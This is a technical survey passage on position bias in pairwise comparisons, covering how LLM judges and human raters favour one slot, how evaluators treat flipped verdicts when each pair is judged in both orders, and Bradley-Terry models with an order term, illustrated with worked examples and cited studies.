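The rank correlation is −0.98. The last judge almost always picks slot A, which makes it highly predictable, although Xu and colleagues describe its comparisons as "close to random noise". A symmetric model gives this judge the same near-zero sensitivity as one that tosses a coin, because both choose each answer about half the time when the order is balanced.

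Weaker judges may also be more prone to position bias, so the correlation does not prove that the bias caused all the low values. The held-out test suggests that it explains some of them but not all. With an order effect in the model, gemma-3n-E4B's sensitivity is 0.61, close to the 0.68 of Llama-4-Maverick, a judge with little position bias. Qwen2.5-7B's sensitivity rises only from 0.20 to 0.24, so position bias explains little of its low value.

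The difference matters to an evaluator who drops the least sensitive judges. Liu and colleagues found that including order effects changed which judges were in the bottom three on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, and its sensitivity rose from 0.01 to 0.60 on a scale that allows for changes in the scores. The same model showed no sensitivity in the held-out In-House test, so an assessment of a judge on one dataset may not hold on another.

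*Who can we trust?* averages the probabilities from the two orders, then fits a sensitivity for each judge as a measure of reliability. The averaging makes the two probabilities consistent, but the sensitivities still include the factor 1 − D². In its tests with eight judges on article summaries, sensitivity correlated with agreement with human scores (0.72) and with a measure of how rarely a judge's preferences formed cycles (0.90).

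That second correlation is evidence that position bias was not the main difference among these eight judges. A judge with a constant order effect still favours the better item in every pair once the two orders are averaged, so its preferences form no circles even if its fitted sensitivity is low. If position bias had caused most of the differences in sensitivity, some judges should have had low sensitivity but few circles.

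Weighting by fitted sensitivity can also improve a ranking when the model omits order. On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues' weighted ranking correlated at 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted one. A judge with strong position bias gives less information per vote, so it is reasonable to reduce its influence somewhat.

The size of the reduction follows from the curves above. Near equal quality, one vote from a judge with no order effect carries a²/4 of information about the gap. For a judge with an order effect, the information is a²(1 − D²)/4 when the model includes β, but a symmetric fit, which omits β, gives a²(1 − D²)²/4. With D = 0.8, these are 36% and 13% of the information from an equally sensitive judge with no order effect. An evaluator who models the order effect needs about 2.8 votes from the biased judge to match one from the unbiased judge, whereas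 the symmetric fit implies 7.7.

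## Judging each pair in both orders: averaging, ties, discarding and modelling

An evaluator who shows a rater every pair in both orders gets two verdicts per pair. The rater either picks the same item twice or picks the same slot twice, which is called a flip. Evaluators handle flips differently, and the method they use can change the estimated quality gap by more than a factor of two.

### One pair under four rules

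Suppose answer A is better than answer B by x = 0.5, the rater has an order effect of β = 1, and the two judgments are independent. A wins with probability σ(0.5 + 1) = 81.8% when it appears first and σ(−(1 − 0.5)) = 37.8% when it appears second. Multiplying these probabilities gives four possible results:

| Result of the two judgments | Probability |
|---|---|
| A wins both | 30.9% |
| B wins both | 11.4% |
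| First slot wins both (flip) | 50.9% |
| Second slot wins both (flip) | 6.9% |

About 58% of the double judgments are flips. The evaluator can average the two win rates, count each flip as half a win for each answer, discard the flips, or keep every verdict along with its slot and fit β.

| Rule | Estimated chance that A beats B | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two win rates | 59.8% | 0.40 |
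| Count a flip as half a win each | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| Keep only consistent pairs | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Fit β | 62.2% | 0.50 |

Averaging and counting a flip as half a win give the same result, because A wins exactly one of the two judgments in every flip. Both rules produce the shrinkage described in the previous section. Fitting β recovers the true gap of 0.5, the average of A's log-odds in the two slots (1.5 and −0.5).

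### What consistent pairs and flips measure

The odds that A wins are e^(x+β) from the first slot and e^(x−β) from the second. For independent judgments, the odds multiply:

P(A wins both) / P(B wins both) = e^(x+β) × e^(x−β) = e^(2x).

The order effect cancels, and the log-odds are twice the quality gap. Because every gap doubles, the Bradley–Terry model still fits the consistent pairs and ranks the items correctly. Halving the fitted scores restores the original scale. Without halving, for example, a 62% chance that A beats B would be estimated as 73%.

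Discarding flips loses much less than 58% of the information. If β is already known, one judgment carries p(1 − p) units of information about the gap, where p is the probability that A wins. The two judgments together carry 0.149 + 0.235 = 0.384 units. The consistent pairs alone carry 0.332 units, or 86% of the total.

Flips provide evidence about the order effect instead. The first slot wins both judgments when A wins from the first slot and loses from the second. The second slot wins both when the reverse happens. Hence

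P(first slot wins both) / P(second slot wins both) = e^(x+β) / e^(x−β) = e^(2β).

This time the quality gap cancels, so an evaluator can pool flips from easy and difficult pairs. If 90 flips favour the first slot and 10 favour the second, β is half the natural logarithm of 9, or 1.10.

The total number of flips is a poor measure of the order effect because a judge's randomness also causes flips. With x = 0.5 and no order effect, independent judgments would still flip 47% of the time, split evenly between the slots. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a measure, intra-pair instability, that combines position bias with this randomness.

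Repeating a judgment in the same order can separate them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a judge's consistency by such repeats, with the prompt and settings also fixed. In the worked example, repeats would disagree 29.8% of the time with A first and 47.0% with A second, an average of 38.4%. The flip rate is 19.4 percentage points higher than this average, which is the square of the difference between A's two win rates (0.44² = 0.194).

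### Dependent judgments and a varying order effect

Both identities require independent judgments. That assumption is doubtful under deterministic decoding, in which a model always outputs its most probable answer. A deterministic judge has a fixed verdict for each prompt in each order, so win rates of 81.8% and 37.8% can only be shares of prompts. Whatever makes the judge favour A on a prompt in one order will probably do so in the other.

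In an extreme case, the judge's perceived lead for A is 0.5 plus logistic noise that varies between prompts but stays the same when the answers swap places. The judge picks A from the first slot if this lead is above −1, and from the second slot if it is above 1. A's win rates are still 81.8% in the first slot and 37.8% in the second. But A now wins both judgments on 37.8% of prompts, and B wins both on 18.2%. In every flip, the judge picks the answer in the first slot both times, so the flip identity would give an infinite β.

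The order effect may also vary between prompts. Suppose β is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, with independent judgments. The identity for consistent pairs still holds because it holds on each prompt for any β. The flip identity gives 0.69, but the average β is 1.

| Result | Independent, β = 1 | Same noise in both orders, β = 1 | Independent, β = 0 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flips | 58% | 44% | 62% |
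| Log-odds from averaging or half wins | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Log-odds from consistent pairs | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Gap after fitting a single β | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| β from flips | 1.00 | Infinite | 0.69 |

Averaging and fitting β use only the win rate in each order, so dependence changes their uncertainty but not their expected results. With the same noise in both orders, the standard error of the fitted gap is 17% larger than one calculated by assuming independence.

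If the quality gap varies between prompts while β stays constant, the flip identity still holds but the consistent-pair identity does not. The gap is likely to vary when the items are chatbots, since one may be better at mathematics and worse at writing.

### Flips as unresolved cases

*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with counts that can be used to test the independence assumption. Four language models each proposed an experiment for 200 small sets of research papers, and an LLM judge compared all 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders. The judge picked the same proposal both times in 950 pairs. The researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these 950 and reported the other 250 separately as order-sensitive, including pairs that the judge called a tie in at least one order.

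GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 consistent pairs and lost in 38, with 72 unresolved. Discarding the unresolved pairs gives log-odds of 0.86, while counting each as half a win for each model gives 0.53.

Counting half wins, GPT-5.2's average win rate was 63%. If the judgments were independent and the quality gap were the same for every set of papers, at least 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47% of the pairs should have been unresolved, but only 36% were. The other five pairs of models also had fewer unresolved cases than the minimum expected under these assumptions.

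The consistent-pair identity therefore does not apply to these data, probably because the gap between two models varied across sets of papers. Halving 0.86 would give 0.43, even lower than the half-win estimate.

The choice of rule affected the ranking less than it affected the size of the gaps between models. Counting all 250 unresolved pairs as ties left the order of the four models unchanged. The researchers also tried a worst case, awarding every unresolved pair to the lower-ranked model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then overtook GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 overtook GLM-5, but the top two models stayed above the bottom two. Readers can run these checks only if the evaluator reports the unresolved pairs.

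The researchers treated each pair as one observation, because counting its two orders as independent would double the apparent sample size. Six pairs shared each set of papers, so even separate pairs were not fully independent. Resampling whole sets of papers instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals by 11–27%.

*BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the ambiguity of each comparison, each rater's error pattern and each judge's position bias in one model, so a disagreement need not count entirely as position bias. It assumes that a rater's error pattern stays the same throughout the evaluation.

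### Flips as ties: gains on one benchmark, losses on another

Counting flips as ties can raise or lower a judge's measured accuracy, depending on how often a tie is the correct answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this with five LLM judges on two benchmarks. Each judge could answer A, B or tie. In the swap condition, it judged each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagreed, the result was counted as a tie.

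The MT-Bench sample had 400 comparisons with human labels, 24% of them ties. The LLMBar sample had 200 pairs in which one response was clearly better but the other had superficially appealing features. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the label:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
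| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Swapping raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points and lowered it on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The paper's text gives the LLMBar losses as 4 to 13 points, but the 13-point loss in its table belongs to a strategy that also changed the prompt. Three of the LLMBar losses remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but none of the MT-Bench gains from swapping alone did.

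The scoring method explains much of this contrast. Flips were counted as ties, and a tie was marked wrong whenever the label was A or B, so every flip on LLMBar scored zero. But a judge that picks the same slot twice is right in one of the two orders. If each flip earned half credit and the original verdicts contained no ties, accuracy would equal the average of the two single-order accuracies. The LLMBar losses therefore do not show that swapping harms scores fitted with the Bradley–Terry model.

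On MT-Bench, extra ties could be correct. Four of the judges called a tie in only 3–4% of comparisons when they saw one order, and swapping raised this to 13–21%, closer to the human rate. Some of the gain probably came from the extra ties rather than from removing a slot preference, since the judges had shown almost no preference between identical responses. That test could, however, miss an order effect between responses that differ slightly.

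A better prompt can reduce flips before any rule applies. Soumik also asked the judges to reason step by step and score five criteria, again in both orders. Claude's ties on MT-Bench fell from 33% with swapping alone to 12%, and its agreement with human labels rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. But the same strategy lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%.

### Flips as half wins in essay scoring

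Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, used LLM judges to compare student essays, then trained a neural network to turn the comparisons into scores. They sampled 5,000 pairs and had each judged in both orders. They labelled a pair 1 or 0 if the same essay won both times, and 0.5 otherwise. A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore became 0.5, where a simple average would give 0.75.

They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Five LLMs judged essays from two collections:

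| Judge | ASAP, uncorrected | ASAP, corrected | TOEFL11, uncorrected | TOEFL11, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.649 | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.645 |

The correction helped in seven of ten cases, and the largest gain was 0.026. Mistral-7B gained the most, and its verdicts also changed most often when the order of the essays was swapped. The correction made results slightly worse for GPT-4o-mini.

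Small gains are unsurprising here because the researchers sampled pairs at random from all ordered pairs, so the uncorrected comparisons were close to balanced. They also stretched the final scores to fit the grading scale, which undoes any shrinkage that affects all gaps equally. They did not test whether using the second call on a new pair would have helped more.

### Averaging probabilities

Some judges supply a probability with each verdict, which makes flips less important. An evaluator can average the probabilities for A from the two orders even when both are above 50%. Averaging probabilities still shrinks the gap, but averaging the log-odds would recover x exactly if the order effect were a constant shift.

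*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* averages probabilities over four prompts. Two text orders and two ways of assigning the labels "1" and "2" to the texts make four combinations, so the method can offset a preference for a label as well as for a slot. In the paper's worked example, the model gives these probabilities that the first text of the original pair is the stronger one:

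| Position of this text | Labelled "1" | Labelled "2" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.996 | 0.301 |
| Second | 0.651 | 0.803 |

The average is 0.688. When this text is in the first position, changing only its label reverses the verdict, so swapping the order without swapping the labels could have missed much of the problem.

Averaging the four log-odds gives 0.842 instead. The difference comes largely from the probability of 0.996, whose log-odds are 5.5. One overconfident probability can therefore dominate an average of log-odds, while averaging probabilities limits its influence.

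The researchers used averaged probabilities for their pairwise results, which therefore do not show how much the correction helped. They also asked models to rate each text from 1 to 9, with five examples in the prompt, and averaged the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Overall, this worked as well as or better than pairwise prompting. For Qwen-2.5-72B and the negativity of political advertisements, the rank correlation with scores from human comparisons was 0.92 for ratings and 0.87 for pairwise judgments. Rating also takes fewer calls, only one per text, and involves no first or second position.

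*Who can we trust?* compared averaged probabilities with a rounded version that counts any item averaging at least 50% as the outright winner. In the worked example, rounding would turn A's 59.8% into a certain win, which would identify the better answer but lose the size of the gap.

Rounding the probabilities gave rankings closer to human scores for six of the eight judges on article summaries. When the researchers combined all eight judges, unrounded probabilities did better, with an average rank correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.47 for rounded ones. Rounding may help when a single judge's probabilities are too inconsistent to trust, but it discards useful information when errors average out across judges.

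### The cost of a second call

Judging a pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) argues that this may not be the best use of the extra calls and proposes estimating the order effect from pairs judged once.

Suppose an evaluator can make 2,000 calls to compare two chatbots. They could judge 1,000 prompts in both orders, or judge 2,000 prompts once each, with half in each order, and fit β. If all judgments are independent, both designs estimate the gap equally precisely. If the noise on a prompt is the same in both orders, as in the extreme case above, double judging needs 36% more calls for the same precision, because the second judgment of a prompt partly repeats the evidence from the first.

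This calculation counts only the judge's calls. New prompts also need new answers, which may cost more than the judgments. If the benchmark has a fixed set of questions, the evaluator may have no new prompts. Swapping the order of the answers then at least gives a deterministic judge a new input.

Fitting β to single-order data also requires a suitable design, such as one with the cycles described earlier. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* sets the shift from the log-odds of the average first-slot probability. This shortcut works well when the items are close in quality but underestimates β when they are not. For example, if β is 1 and the first item is better by 2 in half the pairs and worse by 2 in the other half, the average first-slot probability is 61%, which gives an estimate of only 0.45. Fitting β together with the scores avoids this error.

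An evaluator can combine the two designs by judging most pairs once, in random order, and a smaller sample in both orders. The evaluator can then use that sample to check whether β varies between prompts or with the quality gap.

The choice of judge can affect cost more than the second call does. In Soumik's tests of the combined strategy, which included two calls per evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 71.0% of MT-Bench labels at about $0.001 per evaluation, while Claude Sonnet 4 matched 69.5% at about $0.015.

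### Which rule to use

If one judge compares every pair equally often in both orders, counting each flip as half a win is usually enough to produce a ranking. Fitting β is safer when some pairs are missing or several judges have different order effects. Katoch and colleagues recommend that pairwise evaluations use at least a Bradley–Terry model with a position term, instead of average win rates. Their own analysis also lets the position effect differ between judges.

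Averaging probabilities across the two orders suits a forecast of votes cast in random order (59.8% for A), while fitting β suits an estimate of the preference without an order effect (62.2%). Cai and colleagues make the same distinction and combine judges using the scores fitted with β instead of the averaged probabilities.

Developers collecting training labels should store both verdicts and the position of each response, so that they can apply any of the rules later. Labelling a pair 0.5 when its verdict flips with the order shrinks the score gaps that a reward model learns. Training only on consistent pairs with the usual loss, −log σ(m), where m is the score gap, doubles the gaps. Using −log σ(2m) instead corrects the scale if the two judgments were independent. If they were not, or if each pair has only one verdict, the developer can add an order effect β to the model's log-odds for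 the first response and learn it along with the scores.

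## Order effects in human raters: shifted midpoints and changed sensitivity

Using a constant β means assuming that a slot adds the same amount to the log-odds in every comparison. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than a century, mostly with questions that have a correct answer, such as which of two tones lasted longer. They have found that order can shift the midpoint of the choice curve and also change how sensitive raters are to differences between the items. A constant β can describe only the shift.

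### Type A and Type B effects

In a typical experiment, a person hears or sees two stimuli, one after the other. One stimulus, the standard, is always the same, for example a tone lasting 500 milliseconds (ms). The other, the comparison, varies in length from trial to trial. The standard and comparison come in random order, and the person says which lasted longer. For each order, researchers plot how often people judge the comparison to be longer at each of its lengths. This gives an S-shaped curve called a psychometric function.

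*Duration discrimination* (Schumacher and Voss, 2023) describes two ways order can change this curve. A Type A effect, also called a time-order error, moves the curve sideways, so the midpoint, where people choose each stimulus equally often, no longer matches the length of the standard. A Type B effect changes the slope, so people notice differences more easily in one order than in the other.

Suppose people overrate the second tone by 20 ms, and the log-odds of judging the first tone longer are (first − second − 20)/50. This is a Type A effect, and it is the same as a constant β of −0.4. Now suppose instead that people favour neither position but respond only 80% as strongly to the comparison's length when it comes first. This is a Type B effect. The table shows how often people would be right in each case:

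| Comparison tone | Type A, comparison second | Type A, comparison first | Type B, comparison second | Type B, comparison first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ms | 83% | 69% | 77% | 72% |
| 440 ms | 69% | 83% | 77% | 72% |

With the Type A effect, people are better at judging one tone and worse at the other, and their average accuracy is 76% in both orders. With the Type B effect, they judge both tones more accurately when the comparison comes second. No value of β can produce the Type B effect, because a bonus for one position that raises accuracy for the longer tone must lower it for the shorter one.

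### How common the Type B effect is

In 1899, Lillie Martin and Georg Müller reported a Type B effect in people's comparisons of lifted weights. Later researchers mostly overlooked it. Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues (2024) combined the evidence in a meta-analysis, *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement*. It covered 20 papers on duration and six on other qualities, such as brightness, with one paper in both groups.

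Each paper reported a separate threshold for each order. The threshold is half the distance between the comparison lengths that people judge longer 25% and 75% of the time, so a lower threshold means higher sensitivity. In the Type B example above, the threshold is 55 ms when the comparison comes second and 69 ms when it comes first.

Thresholds were usually lower when the standard came first and the comparison second. The standardised difference, which divides the change in threshold by the spread of thresholds between people, was −0.61 for durations (95% interval −0.82 to −0.40) and −0.86 for other stimuli (−1.07 to −0.65). Among the duration studies, it was −0.67 for standards longer than half a second and −0.23 for shorter ones, where the interval included zero.

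These figures do not give the percentage change in sensitivity, because they depend on how much people differ from one another. They may also be somewhat too large, because many researchers average the two orders, and those who saw no difference had less reason to report the thresholds separately.

### Four explanations

Ellinghaus and colleagues identify four possible explanations. One is psychologist Åke Hellström's sensation-weighting model, in which people give the two stimuli different weights and more easily notice changes in the one with the larger weight.

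Another explanation is that people compare the second stimulus with an internal reference, a running average of the first stimulus and earlier trials. Suppose the first tone makes up 80% of this average and earlier trials, with a mean of 500 ms, make up the rest. When a 560 ms comparison comes first, it is averaged down to 548 ms, so it seems only 48 ms longer than the 500 ms standard. When it comes second, it isn't averaged and seems the full 60 ms longer. This difference produces the 72% and 77% in the table.

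Bayesian models give a similar account. They assume that people combine an uncertain perception with expectations from earlier trials, which pulls their estimates towards the average.

The fourth explanation is that the Type B effect is an artefact of how researchers estimate thresholds. Miguel García-Pérez and Rocío Alcalá-Quintana argued this in 2010 about an influential study of durations. They said its researchers had fitted the wrong curve and had not allowed for lapses, in which a distracted person presses the wrong key.

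Ellinghaus and colleagues reply that researchers have found the effect over many decades using very different methods of analysis, so a single mistake is unlikely to explain it. This is a good answer to the 2010 objection, but it does not rule out a mistake that most of the studies share.

### Milliseconds or log duration

In *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026) describe a possible mistake of this kind. Researchers usually fit curves to duration in milliseconds, but people may respond to its logarithm. A sideways shift on a log scale multiplies every duration by the same factor, so it also stretches or compresses a curve plotted in milliseconds.

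For example, suppose the 25%, 50% and 75% points would be 160, 200 and 250 ms without an order effect. If people overrate the second interval by 10%, these points become 176, 220 and 275 ms when the comparison is first, and about 145, 182 and 227 ms when it is second. The threshold is 49.5 ms in one order and 40.9 ms in the other. An analyst working in milliseconds would see a Type B effect, although on a log scale there is only a Type A effect.

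García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana collected 45 sets of judgments about sounds, each with 1,200 trials. Curves based on duration fitted better than curves based on log duration in only seven. The researchers do not claim that this explains Type B effects in general, and their example cannot produce a Type B effect without a Type A effect.

This artefact is less of a concern for Bradley–Terry scores. When an analyst estimates a free score for each item, the votes determine the spacing of the scores, so the analyst does not have to choose between milliseconds and their logarithm. If the order effect is constant on some scale of quality, the fitted scores can take on that scale.

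### Experiments on very short durations

The running-average model allows people to be more sensitive to the second stimulus but never to the first, whereas Hellström's model allows either. In *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026) looked for greater sensitivity to the first stimulus under the conditions most likely to produce it.

In four experiments with 40 people each, participants compared the durations of two flashes of a red light, or of two periods when the light went off. The standard lasted 80 or 500 ms, and the pause between the stimuli lasted 200 or 900 ms. In all eight combinations of conditions, people were more sensitive when the comparison stimulus came second. The effect was weaker with the shorter pause.

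Kelber and colleagues estimated thresholds with a method that assumes no particular curve, so fitting the wrong curve cannot explain their result. But they measured thresholds in milliseconds, so the log-duration argument could explain part of the effect if their data also contain a sideways shift.

Some earlier experiments had found the reverse effect. Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, found lower thresholds for some short durations when the comparison came first. They used a staircase procedure, in which a computer adjusts the comparison after each answer. Kelber and colleagues point out that with a very short standard, the comparison may approach 0 ms before the procedure finds the 25% point. A Type A effect can then distort the threshold. In their simulations, staircase data from the running-average model showed an apparent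 reverse effect, although the model cannot produce a real one. This may explain the earlier results, but does not prove them wrong.

### Unequal weights in pairwise comparisons

Hellström's weighting can be added to the Bradley–Terry model by giving each slot its own sensitivity:

logit P(first wins) = w₁·s_first − w₂·s_second + β.

With equal weights, this is the usual model with a constant order effect. With unequal weights, the probability no longer depends only on the difference between the scores. The table uses w₁ = 0.8, w₂ = 1 and β = 0:

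| First item's score | Second item's score | Gap | Log-odds for the first | Chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 40% |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Raising both scores by 2 leaves the gap unchanged but lowers the first item's log-odds by 0.4. The second slot therefore has an advantage between two good items and a disadvantage between two bad ones. Rearranging the formula shows why:

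logit P(first wins) = [(w₁ + w₂)/2] × gap + (w₁ − w₂) × average score + β.

The last two terms sum to the order effect for a given pair, which changes linearly with the pair's average quality. β is now the order effect only when the average score is zero, so moving the zero point of the scores also changes β.

Glickman's chess model has the same form, with white's advantage depending on the players' average strength. Its estimate corresponds to weights that differ by only about 0.02, so the two players' strengths count almost equally.

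Unequal weights also affect comparisons with a fixed baseline. If the baseline is always shown second, a constant order effect leaves the gaps between the other systems unchanged, but w₁ = 0.8 shrinks them by 20%, because each system's score counts for only 80% of its value. If the baseline were always shown first, the gaps would keep their full size.

Judging each pair in both orders still helps. Averaging an item's log-odds of being chosen across the two orders cancels both β and the average-score term, leaving the score gap multiplied by the average weight. Pooling the votes instead shrinks the gap, as described earlier, but by an amount that now depends on the pair's average quality.

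To check for unequal weights, an analyst can compare pairs of good items with pairs of bad items, showing each pair in both orders. If the average log-odds of a first-slot win changes with the pair's average quality, the weights are probably unequal. A skewed link would instead make the average log-odds change with the quality gap between the two items.

### Two attractive or two unattractive options

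In *Beware how you compare*, Englund and Hellström (2013) tested whether the two items in a pair carry unequal weight in preferences. They asked students to compare 24 pairs of everyday things, such as apples and pears or a headache and a stomach ache, and to rate how much they liked each item on its own. They could then estimate how strongly each item's rating affected the preference.

In an experiment, 174 students saw two items, one above the other, and connected them with phrases such as "I like more than". The upper item had an average weight of 0.72 and the lower item 0.65. As the model predicts, students tended to favour the upper of two attractive items and the lower of two unattractive ones. For example, on a six-step preference scale, the upper position added 0.13 steps for cinema against concert and subtracted 0.25 steps for toothache against nausea.

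Englund and Hellström argue that the Davidson–Beaver model cannot explain these results, because a constant can favour only one position. The effect is small, though. When both items are rated 2 on a scale from −3 to 3, a difference of 0.07 in the weights changes the preference by 0.14 steps.

The results depended on how the question was worded. Another 168 students saw the items side by side and chose between statements with arrows pointing to the preferred item, so the question did not ask them to compare one particular item with the other. Both weights were 0.76, and the order effect did not change with how attractive the items were.

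These experiments also differed in the position of the items, so they do not completely isolate the effect of wording. But an earlier experiment by the same researchers found unequal weights with items side by side and the "I like more than" wording. An evaluator can reasonably prefer a neutral question, such as "Which response is better?", to "Is response A better than response B?"

Order effects may differ when people experience items one after the other. Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, asked people to choose between successive colour patterns or jingles. The second item had the larger weight, and people favoured it on average. The model can explain this preference if most items were more attractive than people's reference level.

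### Tasting wine and choosing gum

Taste tests can measure the net first-slot preference D directly, because the experimenter can serve the same product twice. In *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues told participants to expect different wines but gave each person the same wine every time. Participants had about 25 seconds for each sample and chose a favourite at the end.

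Of the 32 people who tasted two wine samples, about 69% preferred the first. This gives a D of 0.38 and a β of 0.79, a large effect. With so few tasters, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. The effect was larger among tasters who knew more about wine.

Time to think might reduce order effects. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, offered 207 people at a Boston train station a choice between two similar pieces of bubble gum. An experimenter placed the pieces on a clipboard one after the other and varied which brand came first. People who had to choose within about a second took the first piece 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people told to think about it.

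These percentages are weak evidence that thinking removed the effect, because a difference of 11 points could easily arise by chance with about 113 rapid choices and 94 slower ones. *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know* offers some separate support. In its two studies, people more often chose the item they had seen first, but this tendency was weaker when they took longer to respond. This does not prove that thinking time caused the reduction, since people may take longer for other reasons, such as a difficult choice.

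Carney and Banaji also tested whether an item's good or bad qualities count for more when it comes first, as they would if w₁ were larger than w₂. They showed 31 people photographs of two convicted criminals. On a test of how quickly people associate words and pictures, participants linked the first criminal more closely with being "better for parole", whereas a larger w₁ would have counted against that criminal. But the participants' stated preferences showed no clear order effect, so the result may not apply to deliberate judgments.

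Surveys offer another way to measure order effects. In a discrete-choice survey, people choose between options that differ in features such as price and quality. An analyst can add a constant (β in the notation used here) for the left-hand option. In a conjoint experiment, researchers usually assign the features of each profile at random. The first and second profiles are then equally attractive on average, so people should choose each about half the time if order has no effect.

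### People comparing AI responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found a small imbalance in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset for training reward models. For most pairs of responses, three to five people rated each response separately, then said which was better and by how much. After the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments, Response 2 was preferred in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points. The remaining tasks had no clear winner.

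Response 2 won about 53% of the 7,118 pairs with a clear winner, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the two responses in each pair were equally good and order caused the whole difference, β would be about −0.13. If many pairs contained one clearly better response, β would have to be somewhat more negative.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may have favoured the response they read last. The separate helpfulness ratings show a similar imbalance, with Response 2 rated higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. This fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second, because reading order could have affected the ratings too. Showing some pairs again in the opposite order would help distinguish between the two explanations.

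An analyst could also test the dataset for unequal weights by predicting each preference from the helpfulness ratings of the two responses, as Englund and Hellström did with everyday items, and comparing the two coefficients. Any order effect in the ratings themselves would complicate the comparison.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested for order effects more directly in *PARIKSHA*, an evaluation of 30 language models in ten Indian languages. People compared responses on a smartphone, could call a tie, and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each model appeared equally often as Response A and Response B, and people showed no particular preference for either position.

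The researchers also repeated 10% of the pairs, about 1,970, with the responses swapped. On average, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time. This limits the average order effect in the majority verdicts to less than 10 percentage points, because a response's chance of winning cannot differ between the two orders by more than the share of verdicts that changed.

Memory may have made people look more consistent than they were. Englund and Hellström warn that showing both orders to the same person works poorly when the items are easy to remember and the person wants to seem consistent. In the Hindi part of *PARIKSHA*, 20 models answered 20 prompts, and each response appeared in about 21 comparisons. If the same people judged many of these comparisons, they may have recognised the responses.

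The table puts the estimates on the same scale. The values of β assume that the two items were equally attractive to each person.

| Choice | Share choosing the first, without ties | β |
|---|---|---|
| Same wine twice (Mantonakis and colleagues) | 69% | 0.79 |
| Gum, rapid choice (Carney and Banaji) | 62% | 0.49 |
| Gum, slower choice (Carney and Banaji) | 51% | 0.04 |
| AI responses (Wang and colleagues) | 47% | −0.13, if order is the only cause |

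*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* used existing human votes on 27,734 pairs of responses and assigned the labels A and B at random afterwards. The human split between A and B would therefore have been close to even if every person had chosen the response on the left. The near-even split mentioned at the start does not belong in this table because it provides no evidence about order effects in people. The LLM judges' preference for Response B is meaningful, however, because they saw the responses in the new order.

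### Why an even split can hide opposite biases

Even when researchers keep the original slots, an even split shows only that the biases cancel on average. Suppose half of the raters have a β of 1 and the other half have a β of −1. When two responses are equally good, raters with a β of 1 pick the first response 73% of the time and the others pick it 27% of the time, so the overall rate is 50%.

The biases still shrink the measured quality gap, as they do when a single rater sees each order equally often. A response that is better by 1 wins 69% of the votes in either order, compared with 73% if no rater had an order effect.

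People may well differ in this way, but the evidence is limited. In Englund and Hellström's experiment with the arrows, the average constant was close to zero, while the constants for individual students ranged from −0.68 to 0.69. But each estimate came from only 24 choices. Judging from the spread of the answers, chance alone would give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.2, close to the observed 0.24, so most of the apparent differences between students could be noise.

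Majority votes can hide individual biases even better. Suppose one rater always chooses the first response, another always chooses the second, and a third always chooses the better one. The first two votes cancel out, so the third rater decides every verdict. Swapping the responses never changes the result, although two of the three raters ignore quality. The raters in *PARIKSHA* were probably not this extreme, since Watts and colleagues found moderate agreement between them (kappa 0.54).

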